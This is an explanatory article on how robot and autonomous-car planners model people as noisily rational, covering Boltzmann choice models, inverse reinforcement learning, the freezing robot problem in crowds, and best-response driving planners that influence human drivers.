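# How robots and self-driving cars model human behaviour: the assumption of rationality and the risk of exploitation

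## What does it mean for a robot to model a person as rational?

Robots that work among people have to predict what those people will do. A self-driving car about to change lanes must estimate whether the driver behind will slow down, and a robot arm handing someone a mug must estimate how the person will grasp it. One popular way to make such predictions is to treat the person as rational, which means assuming that people want certain outcomes and choose, at least roughly, the actions that bring them about. If the assumption holds, an engineer who knows what a driver wants can calculate what the driver will do, even in a situation nobody has recorded.

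The planner, the part of the robot that chooses its next movements, uses the prediction. Many planners run in a loop called model predictive control. The planner compares short sequences of movements, such as a few seconds of steering and acceleration, predicts what would follow from each, and selects the best. The robot carries out only the first movement of that sequence, then takes new sensor readings and plans again.

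Replanning matters because predictions about people are often wrong. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017), a summary of work by Dragan's group at the University of California, Berkeley, describes an online study in which 234 people solved route puzzles with a robot avatar. The planner treated each player as a perfect teammate who would carry out their share of the best joint plan. Pairs finished significantly faster when the planner computed a new joint plan after every target the player reached than when it kept to its first plan. Both versions used the same model of the player, so the gain came from replanning. However, the player and the robot shared a goal, unlike two drivers competing for a gap.

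### State, reward and internal state

The state, written x, is everything about a situation at one moment that matters for what happens next. In driving it includes the position, speed and heading of each vehicle and the boundaries of the lanes. Both agents change it. If u_R stands for the robot's action and u_H for the human's, then, as Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, writes it with slightly different letters,

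x(t+1) = f(x(t), u_R(t), u_H(t))

where f stands for the rules, mostly physics, that turn one moment into the next.

A reward function is a formula that scores outcomes for one agent. Sadigh builds the driver's reward as a weighted sum of features. The features are measurable quantities such as the distance to the lane boundary or to another car, and the weights express how much the driver cares about each. Planners add up the score over a horizon of T time steps:

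R_H = sum over t of r_H(x(t), u_R(t), u_H(t); θ_H)

The lowercase r_H is the reward at one moment, and the capital R_H is the total. The robot has its own total, R_R, with parameters θ_R. Both formulas include both agents' actions because a driver's trip gets worse if the robot car cuts in front, and the car's trip gets much worse if the driver fails to brake.

The symbol θ_H stands for the person's internal state: anything that shapes their actions and that the robot cannot observe directly, such as a goal, a driving style, attention or trust. Dragan treats θ_H as a set of parameters of the reward function. This suits driving style well, since an aggressive driver plausibly puts more weight on speed. It is a worse fit for attention, because a distracted driver wants to avoid a collision as much as an attentive one but has not seen the car. Because θ_H is hidden, the robot can at best hold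 a belief about it, which is a probability distribution over its possible values that the planner updates as it observes the person's actions.

### A game that planners do not solve in full

When a robot and a person each have a reward function that depends on what both of them do, they are in what game theorists call a two-player game. The most literal way to model the person as rational would be to assume that they work out an equilibrium of this game, a pair of plans in which neither side could do better by changing only its own plan, and then carry out their part of it.

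Dragan gives three reasons against building a planner on that assumption:

- The computation is intractable.
- When the robot and the human have different reward functions, the game has many equilibria, so even a planner that could compute them all would not know which one the person had in mind.
- People do not make everyday decisions this way, so the solution would describe them badly even if a computer could find it.

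Her group therefore tried simpler models in place of the full game, which differ in how much reasoning they attribute to the person. One is the perfect teammate of the route puzzles, and another is a teammate who looks only one step ahead. People taking an object from a robot tend to choose the grip that is comfortable at that moment, even if they must then twist an arm or change grip to put the object down. A robot that plans for this can hold the object so that the comfortable grip also suits the whole task. The person in this model still maximises a reward, but only over a very short horizon.

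For driving, where the car and the human driver want different things, Dragan's group modelled the driver as choosing a best response. This means the driver treats the car's plan as fixed and picks the action that is best for the driver.

BR(u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

The planner then searches for the plan that serves the robot most once it has counted in that reaction.

chosen u_R = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, BR(u_R))

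Game theorists call this arrangement a leader-follower or Stackelberg game, and it is far easier to compute than an equilibrium between two players who each try to outguess the other. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) uses it to plan the actions of a simulated car. But the driver in the model knows the car's whole plan and never tries to influence it, whereas a real driver sees only what the car has done so far and may well speed up to close the gap.

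### Allowing for noise

A driver who always picks the highest reward is too tidy a model for real data. One deviation, however small, would have probability zero and would contradict it. Most work therefore uses a noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann-rational after the physicist whose formula for the energies of particles has the same shape. Better actions are more probable, but no action is impossible:

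P(u_H | x, u_R, θ_H) = exp(β × R_H) / (sum of exp(β × R_H) over all the actions open to the person)

The number β is the rationality coefficient. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, the person chooses at random when β is zero, and as β grows towards infinity the choice approaches the strictly optimal one. Dragan writes the formula without β, which amounts to setting it to 1.

The formula predates its use in robotics. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Anca Dragan traces it from the economics of the 1940s, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern described choice as maximising utility, to the late 1950s, when the psychologists Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard added noise. Luce proposed that the probability of choosing an option equals its desirability divided by the summed desirability of all options. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) shows that if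 desirability is an exponential function of reward, Luce's rule becomes the Boltzmann formula with β at 1.

The economist Daniel McFadden gave this kind of model an early practical test when he forecast ridership on BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, before it opened. He recalls in Access Magazine that the official forecast gave BART about 15 percent of work trips, while his gave it 6.3 percent. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2 percent. He adds that his team was partly right for the wrong reasons, because it had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus. Errors about individuals can cancel out in a total, but they can't when a car has to predict one driver.

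Theorists have since offered deeper reasons for the exponential shape. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) starts from a person who settles for a satisfactory reward instead of the best one. If an observer knows only that, the Boltzmann distribution is the one that adds no further assumptions, and β falls as the person tolerates a larger shortfall. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the same shape from a short list of axioms. The central axiom is that the relative preference between two actions must not depend on which other actions are available. Neither argument is evidence that drivers behave this way, because the 2020 argument concerns what an observer may assume, and Pitis offers the axioms as rules for how an artificial agent should choose, not as a description of people.

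The axiom about other available actions also causes a problem for robots. Suppose a person can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, and both paths are equally good. The formula gives each a probability of one half. If the robot instead counts three nearly identical paths on the right, the predicted chance of going left drops to a quarter, although nothing about the left path has changed. Bobu and colleagues point out that Luce had distinct options in mind, whereas any path through space has countless near-copies.

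### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

All of these formulas need a reward function for the person, and nobody can read one off a driver. Inverse reinforcement learning is the usual way to get it: estimating a person's reward function from the behaviour they show. Ordinary planning goes from a reward to the behaviour that earns it, and the inverse problem runs the other way. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed it for behaviour that is strictly optimal. With the noisily rational model it becomes a matter of updating a belief b:

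new b(θ_H) ∝ old b(θ_H) × P(u_H | x, u_R, θ_H)

Each candidate θ_H gains probability according to how likely it made the observed behaviour. If a driver keeps a long distance to the car ahead, candidates that put a high weight on distance become more probable and the others become less probable.

Behaviour alone does not determine which reward function a person is optimising. A reward function that gives zero to every outcome makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any driver perfectly. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with part of this ambiguity by choosing, among the distributions over routes that match the observed behaviour on average, the one that adds no further assumptions. This gives the same exponential formula, now applied to whole routes, so routes with equal reward are equally probable.

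"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The model learned a reward based on 22 features of a route, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. On 7,403 trips not used in training, the route it rated most probable shared on average 78.8 percent of its distance with the route the driver took. A model that always predicted the fastest route reached 72.4 percent, so the learned reward added only 6.4 percentage points to what could be predicted by assuming that taxi drivers want to save time. In nearly half the trips, the learned model's prediction still missed more than a tenth of the route. The test also covered only the choice of streets, where drivers did not have to consider what a robot would do next.

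The method assumes that people are rational and does not test whether they are. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most algorithms of this kind assume that the observed behaviour is optimal, Boltzmann-rational, or optimal for a closely related objective that also rewards randomness. If people act on some other principle, the algorithm still returns a reward function, but it is wrong. In the interview, Dragan says of her field that "we get away with pretty simple models until we don't".

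### An invented example: merge or wait

A small example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on β. A self-driving car can either wait or merge into a lane where a human driver is approaching from behind. If it merges, the driver can either brake or hold speed.

| What happens | Car's reward R_R | Driver's reward R_H |
|---|---|---|
| Car merges, driver brakes | 1 | −0.2 |
| Car merges, driver holds speed | −10 | −10 |
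| Car waits | 0 | 0.5 |

A strictly rational driver brakes, because braking scores −0.2 for the driver and not braking scores −10. A planner that counts on this best response has the car merge, because merging scores 1 for the car and waiting scores 0. The driver ends up 0.7 worse off than if the car had waited.

If both sides decide at the same moment, there is more than one equilibrium. In one, the car merges and the driver brakes, which is better for the car. In another, the car waits and the driver holds speed, which is better for the driver. This is also an equilibrium because the car does best to wait if the driver is going to hold speed, and if the car waits, the driver gets 0.5 whatever they do. The best-response model lets the car move first, which selects the outcome that favours the car.

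Now let the driver be noisily rational. After a merge, the chance of braking is

P(brake) = exp(−0.2β) / (exp(−0.2β) + exp(−10β)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−9.8β))

and the car's expected reward from merging is 1 × P(brake) − 10 × (1 − P(brake)), or 11 × P(brake) − 10. Waiting always brings 0, so merging pays only if the driver brakes with a probability above 10/11, about 0.91.

| β | Chance that the driver brakes | Car's expected reward from merging | Car's choice |
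|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9999 | 0.999 | merge |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | −0.36 | wait |
| 0 | 0.50 | −4.5 | wait |

The car's decision switches at a β of about 0.235. The driver's preferences are the same in every row, and braking is the more likely response for any β above zero. The car's decision changes with the planner's estimate of how reliably the driver acts on those preferences.

However, Pitis shows that only the product of β and the scale of the rewards can be inferred from choices, so a value such as 0.2 means nothing by itself. If the driver's rewards are multiplied by five, so that braking scores −1 and a crash −50, a β of 0.2 again gives a braking probability of 0.9999. With only two actions to choose from, rising curves other than the exponential also satisfy the axiom about other available actions, and they could put the chance of braking on the other side of 0.91.

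## Why can a robot not simply keep out of people's way?

In the merging example, a car that waits never depends on the driver braking. A robot could follow that policy everywhere by predicting where each person is going, treating those paths as fixed, and steering through whatever space is left. Roboticists call this predict-then-act. According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), nearly every study of robots among people before 2010 used this design. These studies go back to the 1990s, when a robot called RHINO guided visitors through a museum in Bonn.

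A predict-then-act planner needs no reward function or β, only a person's likely path with a margin for error. This is enough in a quiet corridor. But when the surroundings become complex enough, as they can in a dense crowd, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours even though a usable path typically exists. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*.

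### How a crowd closes off every path

Many planners track people with a Kalman filter, a method for estimating the position and velocity of moving things from noisy measurements. Alongside each estimate the filter keeps a covariance, Σ, which describes how wrong the estimate may be. To look ahead, it carries both forward one step at a time:

next Σ = A × Σ × Aᵀ + Q

A is the rule that moves a person's predicted position forward at their current velocity, and Q is the uncertainty added by unpredictable changes of pace or direction. Only a new measurement can shrink Σ, and the robot has no measurements of the future. Trautman (2013) points out in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that the prediction can therefore become uninformative very quickly.

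This uncertainty can fill a room within seconds. Suppose, for illustration, that the estimate of a person's sideways velocity has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second. Even if Q is zero, the standard deviation of the person's predicted sideways position is 0.3 metres after one second and 1.2 metres after four. A planner that stays two standard deviations away on both sides must then avoid a strip 4.8 metres wide at four seconds. Three people spread evenly across a 12-metre hall would block it completely.

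The obvious cure is better prediction. Several groups built more detailed models of individual walkers. Du Toit and Burdick reasoned that a robot that replans will get new measurements before it reaches anyone, so the planner can hold the uncertainty at the level of the sensor noise. Trautman accepts that this works if the crowd is sparse enough, but he argues that it cannot work in general, because freezing persists even if the planner knows exactly where all n people will walk. The cost of a robot path f_R is then

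J(f_R) = c(f_R, f_1, ..., f_n)

where f_1 to f_n are the people's paths, and c adds the length of the robot's path to penalties for collisions. The planner can vary only f_R. Each additional person takes up some of the same floor, so the cost of the best remaining path rises with n. Uncertainty spreads every person over a larger part of the floor, which can only raise the cost further.

This can happen without a packed crowd. If a few people walk shoulder to shoulder, the planner has to route the robot around the whole group, even if they would let it through. In one cafeteria run that Trautman describes, the robot hit a wall while trying to make way.

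In this argument, knowing people's paths "exactly" means knowing paths that stay the same whatever the robot does. People in a crowd do not have such paths, because they step aside for one another. If they never gave way, stopping would be the right decision. The argument also does not establish the density at which freezing begins, which can only be found by experiment.

### Planning for people who make room

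People get through crowds because each person shifts their path a little, which opens gaps. A robot's planner can use these gaps only if it predicts how people will respond to what the robot does.

A robot could predict how people would respond to each path it might take, as the best-response model does for drivers. Trautman rejects this approach for crowds because it assumes that the robot can fully control the people around it. He thinks it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous.

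He and Krause instead treat the robot as one more member of the crowd and predict everyone's paths together. Their model, interacting Gaussian processes, starts from a separate prediction for each agent, including the robot. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole smooth paths, which the researchers fit to recorded walks. The model multiplies these separate predictions by a term that makes close encounters improbable:

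P(f_R, f_1, ..., f_n) ∝ (product over agents of P(f_i)) × (product over pairs and time steps of (1 − α × exp(−d² / 2h²)))

Here d is the distance between two agents at that moment, h sets how much room they keep, and α sets how strongly they avoid each other. Trautman chose α between 0.9 and 0.99. When α is 0.99, the term is 0.01 if two agents would be in the same spot at the same moment, 0.40 if they are h apart, and 0.99 if they are 3h apart, so distant agents hardly affect each other.

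When a person and a robot head straight for each other, the most likely path for each, predicted separately, is a straight line. But the planner multiplies the probability of the two straight lines together by 0.01 at the moment they would meet. The most probable combination is therefore one in which both paths bend a little. The planner selects that combination and revises it as new measurements arrive.

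This model uses no reward functions. It replaces the assumption that people are rational with the assumption that they usually avoid each other and will do the same for a robot. If a particular person does not avoid the robot, the measurements gradually outweigh that assumption as the distance shrinks, and the robot goes round them.

### The cafeteria experiments

Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested the idea at lunchtime in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. The robot had to travel six metres through a 20-square-metre area between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. Between five and thirty people were usually there, and nobody told them how to behave, although signs at the doors warned of a robot. Overhead cameras tracked the crowd, but the planner received data on only the five people most likely to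 collide with the robot. In about three months the team attempted around 800 runs and collected 488.

People cannot make room for a robot they have not noticed. The first version, a low base with a laptop on top, was nearly invisible to customers once there were more than 0.3 people per square metre. The team built it up to roughly the size of a human torso and added a sun hat and a tablet for a face.

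An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. These runs counted as unsafe.

| Planner | Predicts where people want to go | Expects mutual avoidance | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative | yes | no | 126 | 63% |
| Interacting Gaussian processes | no | yes | 89 | 28% |
| The same, with several possible goals per person | yes | yes | 108 | 19% |

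The top two rows give the most informative comparison. The non-cooperative planner had the better model of each individual, since it had learned where people linger and how they move between food stations, but it did more than twice as badly, as expected from the argument about perfect prediction. At densities of 0.55 people per square metre and above, it was unsafe in more than 80 percent of runs. Above 0.8, where customers stood almost shoulder to shoulder, all three planners failed consistently.

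The team also tried a purely reactive planner, which drove straight towards the goal at the highest speed that looked safe for the next half second. It had no unsafe runs, but it never crossed a crowd with an average density above 0.55, because it stood still until enough people had left. Six people driving the robot by remote control outperformed every planner at all densities, though the planner with several goals was nearly as fast.

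The size of the advantage depends partly on the setting. The non-cooperative planner tended to creep along the walls, where the robot's movements were too imprecise to avoid contact. In a wider space, some of those runs might have succeeded. An operator walked within a few metres of the robot on every run, which probably affected how people behaved around it. Around 300 attempts are missing from the counts, which could shift the percentages if more runs are missing for one planner than for another.

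### How robots predict pedestrians

The cafeteria planners learned from months of walks through one room. Most robots use a model that can be applied in other places. The simplest is the constant-velocity model, which predicts that a person will keep moving in the same direction at the same speed. It needs no data about the place, but it cannot predict when someone will turn towards a door.

The social force model, which Helbing and Molnar introduced in the 1990s, treats a pedestrian like a particle. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, write the total force on person i as

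F_i = (repulsion from each nearby person) + (repulsion from each wall) + (attraction to the destination)

and the person accelerates in the direction of F_i. The forces are psychological, not physical. If the robot counts as one of the nearby people, the model predicts that pedestrians will move aside for it, and Trautman's interaction term builds on the same idea.

Goal-directed prediction comes closest to the rational human model. In 2009 Ziebart and colleagues applied the method they had used on taxi drivers to a large set of recorded walks in an office. As Trautman describes it, the robot then took the route that would least disrupt people's predicted paths. This handles doors and corners well, but the robot still treats the predicted paths as fixed, so the freezing argument applies to it in a dense enough crowd.

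### When a simple prediction is enough

*How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of predictor matters. Pairs of participants built towers from coloured blocks at tables around a space 3.5 metres square, while a robot drove from table to table and repeatedly crossed their paths. The final data cover 80 people, half at the University of Michigan and half at the LAAS-CNRS laboratory in Toulouse. Each pair worked alongside five versions of the robot, which used the same planner and differed only in how they predicted people's movements.

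One version did not perceive people at all. The table gives the other four versions' prediction error, which is the average distance between a person's predicted and actual positions over the next 4.8 seconds.

| Prediction rule | Michigan | Toulouse |
|---|---|---|
| People stay where they are | 1.44 m | 1.25 m |
| Constant velocity | 1.15 m | 0.93 m |
| Human Scene Transformer, a neural network trained on recorded pedestrians | 1.20 m | 1.09 m |
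| CoHAN, which plans the robot's and the people's paths jointly | 1.51 m | 0.95 m |

Constant-velocity prediction had the lowest average error at both sites. However, lower error was associated with lower joint productivity, measured as tasks completed per second by the person and the robot, and had no significant relationship with how uncomfortable people felt. Stratton and colleagues suggest that average error does not show which mistakes a predictor makes. If the predictor underestimates a person's speed, the robot may try to cross in front of them and end up blocking them, while another error of the same size could be harmless.

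The robot that did not perceive people achieved higher joint productivity than either the neural network or CoHAN. It drove directly to its goals at no more than 0.3 metres per second and left people to avoid it. Some participants found it more predictable, but they reported more discomfort with it than with the neural network. At both sites, people walked faster when the robot took more roundabout paths, so here a robot could keep out of people's way only by getting less done.

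The cooperative predictors also assumed that people would help to avoid collisions, which participants often did not do. Stratton and colleagues calculated each side's responsibility, a score that is positive if an agent moves to prevent a coming collision and negative if it moves towards one. In Toulouse the robot scored 0.183 and the people 0.024. In Michigan the robot scored 0.032 and the people −0.041, which means that on average the people made collisions slightly more likely and left the robot to avoid them, much as a pedestrian might step out in front of a car that always brakes. The Michigan robot weighed 24.5 kilograms and the Toulouse robot 226.8, which may explain the difference, although the two groups also differed in age and country. CoHAN assumes that both sides contribute equally to avoiding collisions, and its error was much larger in Michigan.

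These results do not contradict the cafeteria findings. Two people in 12.25 square metres is a density of 0.16 per square metre, about half the level at which Trautman's non-cooperative planner became unsafe in most runs. At the lower density there is usually a way round, and a planner that replans 50 times a second can correct a crude prediction before it matters. CoHAN's heavier computation limited it to replanning eight times a second, so the planners differed in more than their prediction rules. The study does challenge the assumption that people will cooperate with a robot as they do with each other.

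### Estimating who will cooperate

If some people make room and others do not, a planner can try to tell them apart. A widely used method called ORCA has each agent take exactly half the responsibility for avoiding a collision. Jafari and colleagues describe a successor, AVOCADO, which instead keeps updating its estimate of each neighbour's share.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds*, attribute much of the freezing problem to the planner's horizon, which is how far ahead it looks. The planner misses conflicts that are about to develop if the horizon is short, and becomes overcautious if it is long because distant predictions are so uncertain. Their system uses a neural network to classify each visible pedestrian as cooperative or non-cooperative from their recent path. A second learned component then sets the horizon, and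 the planner keeps a smaller safety distance from cooperative people. They report half as many collisions as the best earlier methods, and the robot failed to arrive within the allotted time in 0.8 percent of runs.

However, the network was trained to recognise cooperation using labels that a simulator generated from its own pedestrians' reactions. These labels do not show whether real people fall into the same two groups. The more serious error is to mistake a non-cooperative person for a cooperative one, because the robot then passes too close to someone who is not going to move. The opposite error leads the robot to take a detour.

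A robot that rarely times out can also collide with people often. Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2027), in *TASC*, trained a service robot by trial and error among simulated pedestrians in a room ten metres square. Across 30,000 test episodes, it timed out in fewer than 0.5 percent at every crowd size, so by the usual measure it hardly ever froze. But it collided with a pedestrian in 4.5 percent of episodes with five people in the room and in 17.4 percent with ten. The training had penalised a timeout as heavily as a collision, which discouraged waiting.

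In most of these collisions, the person walked into the robot. With ten pedestrians, the person was approaching faster than the robot in 78 percent of the collisions, and the robot was within their field of view in 94 percent. Malmir and colleagues then added a rule that stopped the robot whenever contact was less than two seconds away. With ten people, collisions rose to 30.9 percent and timeouts to 14 percent, because the simulated pedestrians steered around the robot but did not slow down for it, and walked into it once it had stopped. Malmir and colleagues expect a temporary stop to be the safer failure among real people, but have not yet tested the robot with real people.

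## How does a car plan when it expects other drivers to respond rationally?

Trautman objected to planning a robot's path through a crowd by predicting how people would respond to each path it might take, because this treats people as if the robot controlled them. Sadigh and colleagues' 2016 best-response planner uses this approach for driving. The car can merge ahead of another driver because the planner predicts that the driver will brake, whereas a car that treats the driver as a moving obstacle merges behind them.

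This makes the car the leader in a leader-follower game. In the merging example, the car merges when it leads, and the driver brakes and gets −0.2. If the rewards stay the same but the driver leads, by making it clear that they will hold their speed, the car would lose 10 by merging. Its best reply is then to wait, and the driver gets 0.5.

### Learning what a driver wants

To predict a response, the planner needs the driver's reward function. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a dissertation that includes the 2016 work, builds it from five features:

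- how close the driver's car is to the edge of the road
- how close it is to the middle of a lane
- the squared difference between its speed and the speed limit
- how well its heading lines up with the road
- how close it is to the other car, with a gap ahead or behind counting for more than an equal gap to the side

To find the weight of each feature, the team recorded one person driving in a simulator among several automated cars. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to find the weights that made this person's driving most probable under the noisily rational model. Because steering and acceleration vary continuously, the team could not compare the recorded driving with every possible path. Sadigh therefore used a method that only requires the recorded driving to be better than similar alternatives.

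The planner applied one person's weights to every driver it met. The automated cars in the recordings also followed routes fixed in advance, so the driver had nothing to gain by trying to influence them. This second limitation matters more for the rest of this section, because such data cannot show whether people try to influence a car that does respond.

### What the model assumes the driver knows

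Sadigh starts with a fairly realistic driver, who watches what the car has done so far, guesses what it will do next, and plans around that guess. The car's planner would then have to model the guess as well. Sadigh avoids this by assuming that the guess is correct, so the driver in the model knows the car's whole plan in advance. Sadigh justifies the assumption by arguing that the planning horizon is short enough for people to extrapolate the car's movements well.

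The planner then has to solve one optimisation inside another, because it must compute the driver's best response, u_H*(u_R), to a plan u_R before it can score that plan. Engineers call the combined system of car and driver underactuated because the planner directly controls only part of it, the car, and influences the driver through their reaction to what the car does.

The team assumed that people are noisily rational when it learned the weights, but the planner uses only the single most probable response, so it treats drivers as more reliable than the learning step does. As a next step, Sadigh lists a planner that uses the full range of probabilities.

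### Optimising through the driver's response

Even a short plan contains many numbers, because the car needs a steering value and an acceleration value for each time step. The planner cannot try every combination. It starts with a rough plan and improves it using the gradient, which is the rate at which R_R changes as each number in the plan changes. Changing the car's plan affects its reward directly, and also through the driver:

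dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H) × (du_H*/du_R)

The planner can compute ∂R_R/∂u_R and ∂R_R/∂u_H from the formula for R_R. The remaining term, du_H*/du_R, is the rate at which the driver's best response changes with the car's plan. The planner has no formula for u_H* to differentiate, because u_H* is the result of the inner optimisation.

However, u_H* maximises R_H, and at the top of a smooth hill the slope is zero:

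∂R_H/∂u_H = 0 when u_H = u_H*(u_R)

This is true for every plan the car might choose. If the car's plan changes slightly, the driver's best response must shift by just enough to keep the slope at zero. Differentiating both sides with respect to u_R expresses this requirement:

(∂²R_H/∂u_H²) × (du_H*/du_R) + ∂²R_H/(∂u_H ∂u_R) = 0

Solving for the unknown term gives

du_H*/du_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ × ∂²R_H/(∂u_H ∂u_R)

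For plans with many numbers, the second derivatives are matrices and ⁻¹ stands for the matrix inverse.

An invented example makes it possible to check the minus sign. Suppose that a merge takes c metres from the distance the driver likes to keep, and that the driver wins back b metres by braking. The driver dislikes braking, and dislikes the remaining shortfall, c − b, even more:

R_H = −b² − 3 × (c − b)²

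Setting the derivative of R_H with respect to b to zero gives −2b + 6(c − b) = 0, so the driver's best response is b = 0.75c. For each extra metre the car takes, the driver gives way by another 0.75 metres. The general formula gives the same number, since the second derivative of R_H with respect to b is −8, the mixed derivative is 6, and −(1/−8) × 6 = 0.75. Without the leading minus sign, the result would be −0.75. The planner would predict that the driver closes the gap as the car cuts in more sharply, and would adjust the car's plan in the wrong direction.

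The example also shows how strongly the driver's expected response can affect the plan. Let the car gain 2 for each metre it takes, because it merges sooner, and lose the square of the remaining shortfall, because the cars end up too close:

R_R = 2c − (c − b)²

A planner that expects no response sets b to zero and takes 1 metre. A planner could instead look for an equilibrium, in which c is best for the car given b and b is best for the driver given c. It can find one by adjusting b and c in turn until neither changes. The 2016 approach includes the driver's rate of response in the gradient, so each extra metre seems to add only 0.25 metres to the shortfall.

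| How the car plans | Metres the car takes | Metres the driver gives back | Car's reward | Car's reward if the driver gives nothing back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects no response | 1 | 0.75 | 1.94 | 1 |
| Finds an equilibrium | 4 | 3 | 7 | −8 |
| Leads, and counts on the driver's response | 16 | 12 | 16 | −224 |

The leader earns the most if the prediction is right and loses by far the most if it is wrong. The exact figures depend on the invented rewards, but the difference has a general cause, which is that only the leader takes extra space in the expectation that the driver will make up for it.

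The derivation assumes that the driver's best response changes smoothly with the car's plan. If braking and changing lanes are about equally good for the driver, a small change in the plan can switch the driver's response from one to the other, which the formula doesn't account for. The derivation also fails if the driver is already braking as hard as possible, because the best response is then at a limit rather than at a smooth peak of the driver's reward. Since the planner improves a starting plan step by step, it may settle on a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall.

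Planning this way also takes longer. In the driving simulations in *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (2021), planning with a best-response model took about four times as long as planning with a naive prediction that ignored the car's effect on the other driver.

### What the car did to other drivers

Sadigh and colleagues tested the planner by giving the car an incentive to change what the driver did. The car's basic reward resembled the reward learned for the driver, so the car avoided collisions and kept up its speed. In each of three scenarios, the team added a term that depended on the driver's behaviour.

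In the highway scenario, the extra term rewarded the car when the human driver went slowly. The car moved from the neighbouring lane into the space in front of the person, who then had to brake. In another scenario, the car was ahead of the driver in the same lane, and its reward depended on how far left or right the driver went. It straddled two lanes, which left the driver only the third. At a four-way stop, the car's reward was higher if the driver crossed first, and it backed up slightly. Dragan explains that backing up makes it safer for the driver to go and in effect works as a signal.

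The planner found these manoeuvres itself. The designers specified only the result they wanted, and the planner chose movements that would produce it according to its model of the driver. Sadigh and colleagues report that the car also influenced people without an explicit incentive to do so, merging in front of a driver when this helped it reach its own goal faster.

These behaviours might have worked only on the simulated driver, who responds exactly as the planner predicts. Sadigh therefore recruited ten people (two women and eight men) who had held a driving licence for at least two years. They used a steering wheel and pedals to drive in a simulator that showed the road from above. The study compared the car's basic reward with versions of it that included the extra term.

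| Scenario | Measure | Result with the extra term | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the driver down | Squared speed of the driver's car | Lower | F(1,160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
| Move the driver left or right | Sideways position of the driver's car | Further left or right, as intended | F(2,227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001 |
| Let the driver cross first | Who crossed first | The driver did so more often | χ²(1,129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

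All three effects went in the intended direction and are very unlikely to be due to chance. In the highway scenario, though, people's speeds moved towards the simulated driver's ideal response without matching it. The tests also combine many measurements of the same ten people, so they are much better evidence that the effect exists than that it would be similar across drivers in general.

The study's implications for the planner depend on which baseline it used. Dragan describes the baseline as a car that treated the person as an obstacle, which would make the study a test of the best-response model against the older approach. Sadigh says the study tested whether the car's reward function would affect the driver's behaviour, using a car without the extra reward term as the baseline. If Sadigh's account is right, the study is good evidence that a car can influence drivers in a chosen way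 using a rough model of them, but weaker evidence that such a model makes a car more efficient when it isn't rewarded for what the driver does.

In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) report that a car using the best-response model was more efficient than one that treated the person as a moving obstacle. They also extend the planner so that the car can probe drivers to learn their style.

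All these interactions took place in a simulator, where nobody could get hurt and a driver risked little by waiting to see whether the car would back down. They also involved only one human driver at a time. Sadigh points out that it is not even clear how to formulate the problem with several drivers, who also react to each other.

### Planning with a teammate

The best-response driver has their own goals and knows the car's plan. Other models from the same research group differ in both respects, and the simplest assumes that the person wants exactly what the robot wants. The planner can then choose both agents' actions at once, as if the person were an extra set of motors:

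chosen (u_R, u_H) = the pair that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H)

This was the perfect teammate from the route puzzles. Dragan also describes a version of that robot that could replan before the player reached a target. By assuming the player was rational, it inferred from their movements which target they were heading for.

A planner for merges can use the same approach by looking for the best joint plan for both cars. In the merging example, it would choose merging and braking, as the leader does. The two methods can predict different responses if the driver has a third option, such as making room by changing lanes. If changing lanes gives the car 1.5 and the driver −0.5, the joint total is 1.0, compared with 0.8 if the driver brakes, so a joint planner predicts a lane change. The best-response model still predicts braking, because −0.2 is better for the driver than −0.5.

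Replanning can correct such a mistake once the driver has started to brake, but on a motorway the car may by then have moved into a space that the driver has not left for it. A wrong guess about a teammate in a route puzzle wastes only a few seconds.

The short-sighted teammate of the handover study also shares the robot's reward, but considers only the present moment:

u_H(t) = the action that maximises r_R(x(t), u_R(t), u_H(t))

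In that study, the reward was the person's comfort, so any reward the robot gained by influencing the person during the handover was also a gain for the person. The robot's search for a good way to hold the object is mathematically very close to the driving planner, since both choose the action that earns the most reward given the person's predicted response. But the car's reward is separate from the other drivers' interests, so it can gain by influencing them in ways that don't benefit them.

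### A driver who tries to influence the car

The 2016 planner's main weakness is that its model leaves out drivers who try to influence the car, such as those who close the gap because they expect the car to give up. In the merging example, such a driver is trying to lead. If the car also acts as leader, it merges while the driver holds speed, and both get −10 unless one backs down in time.

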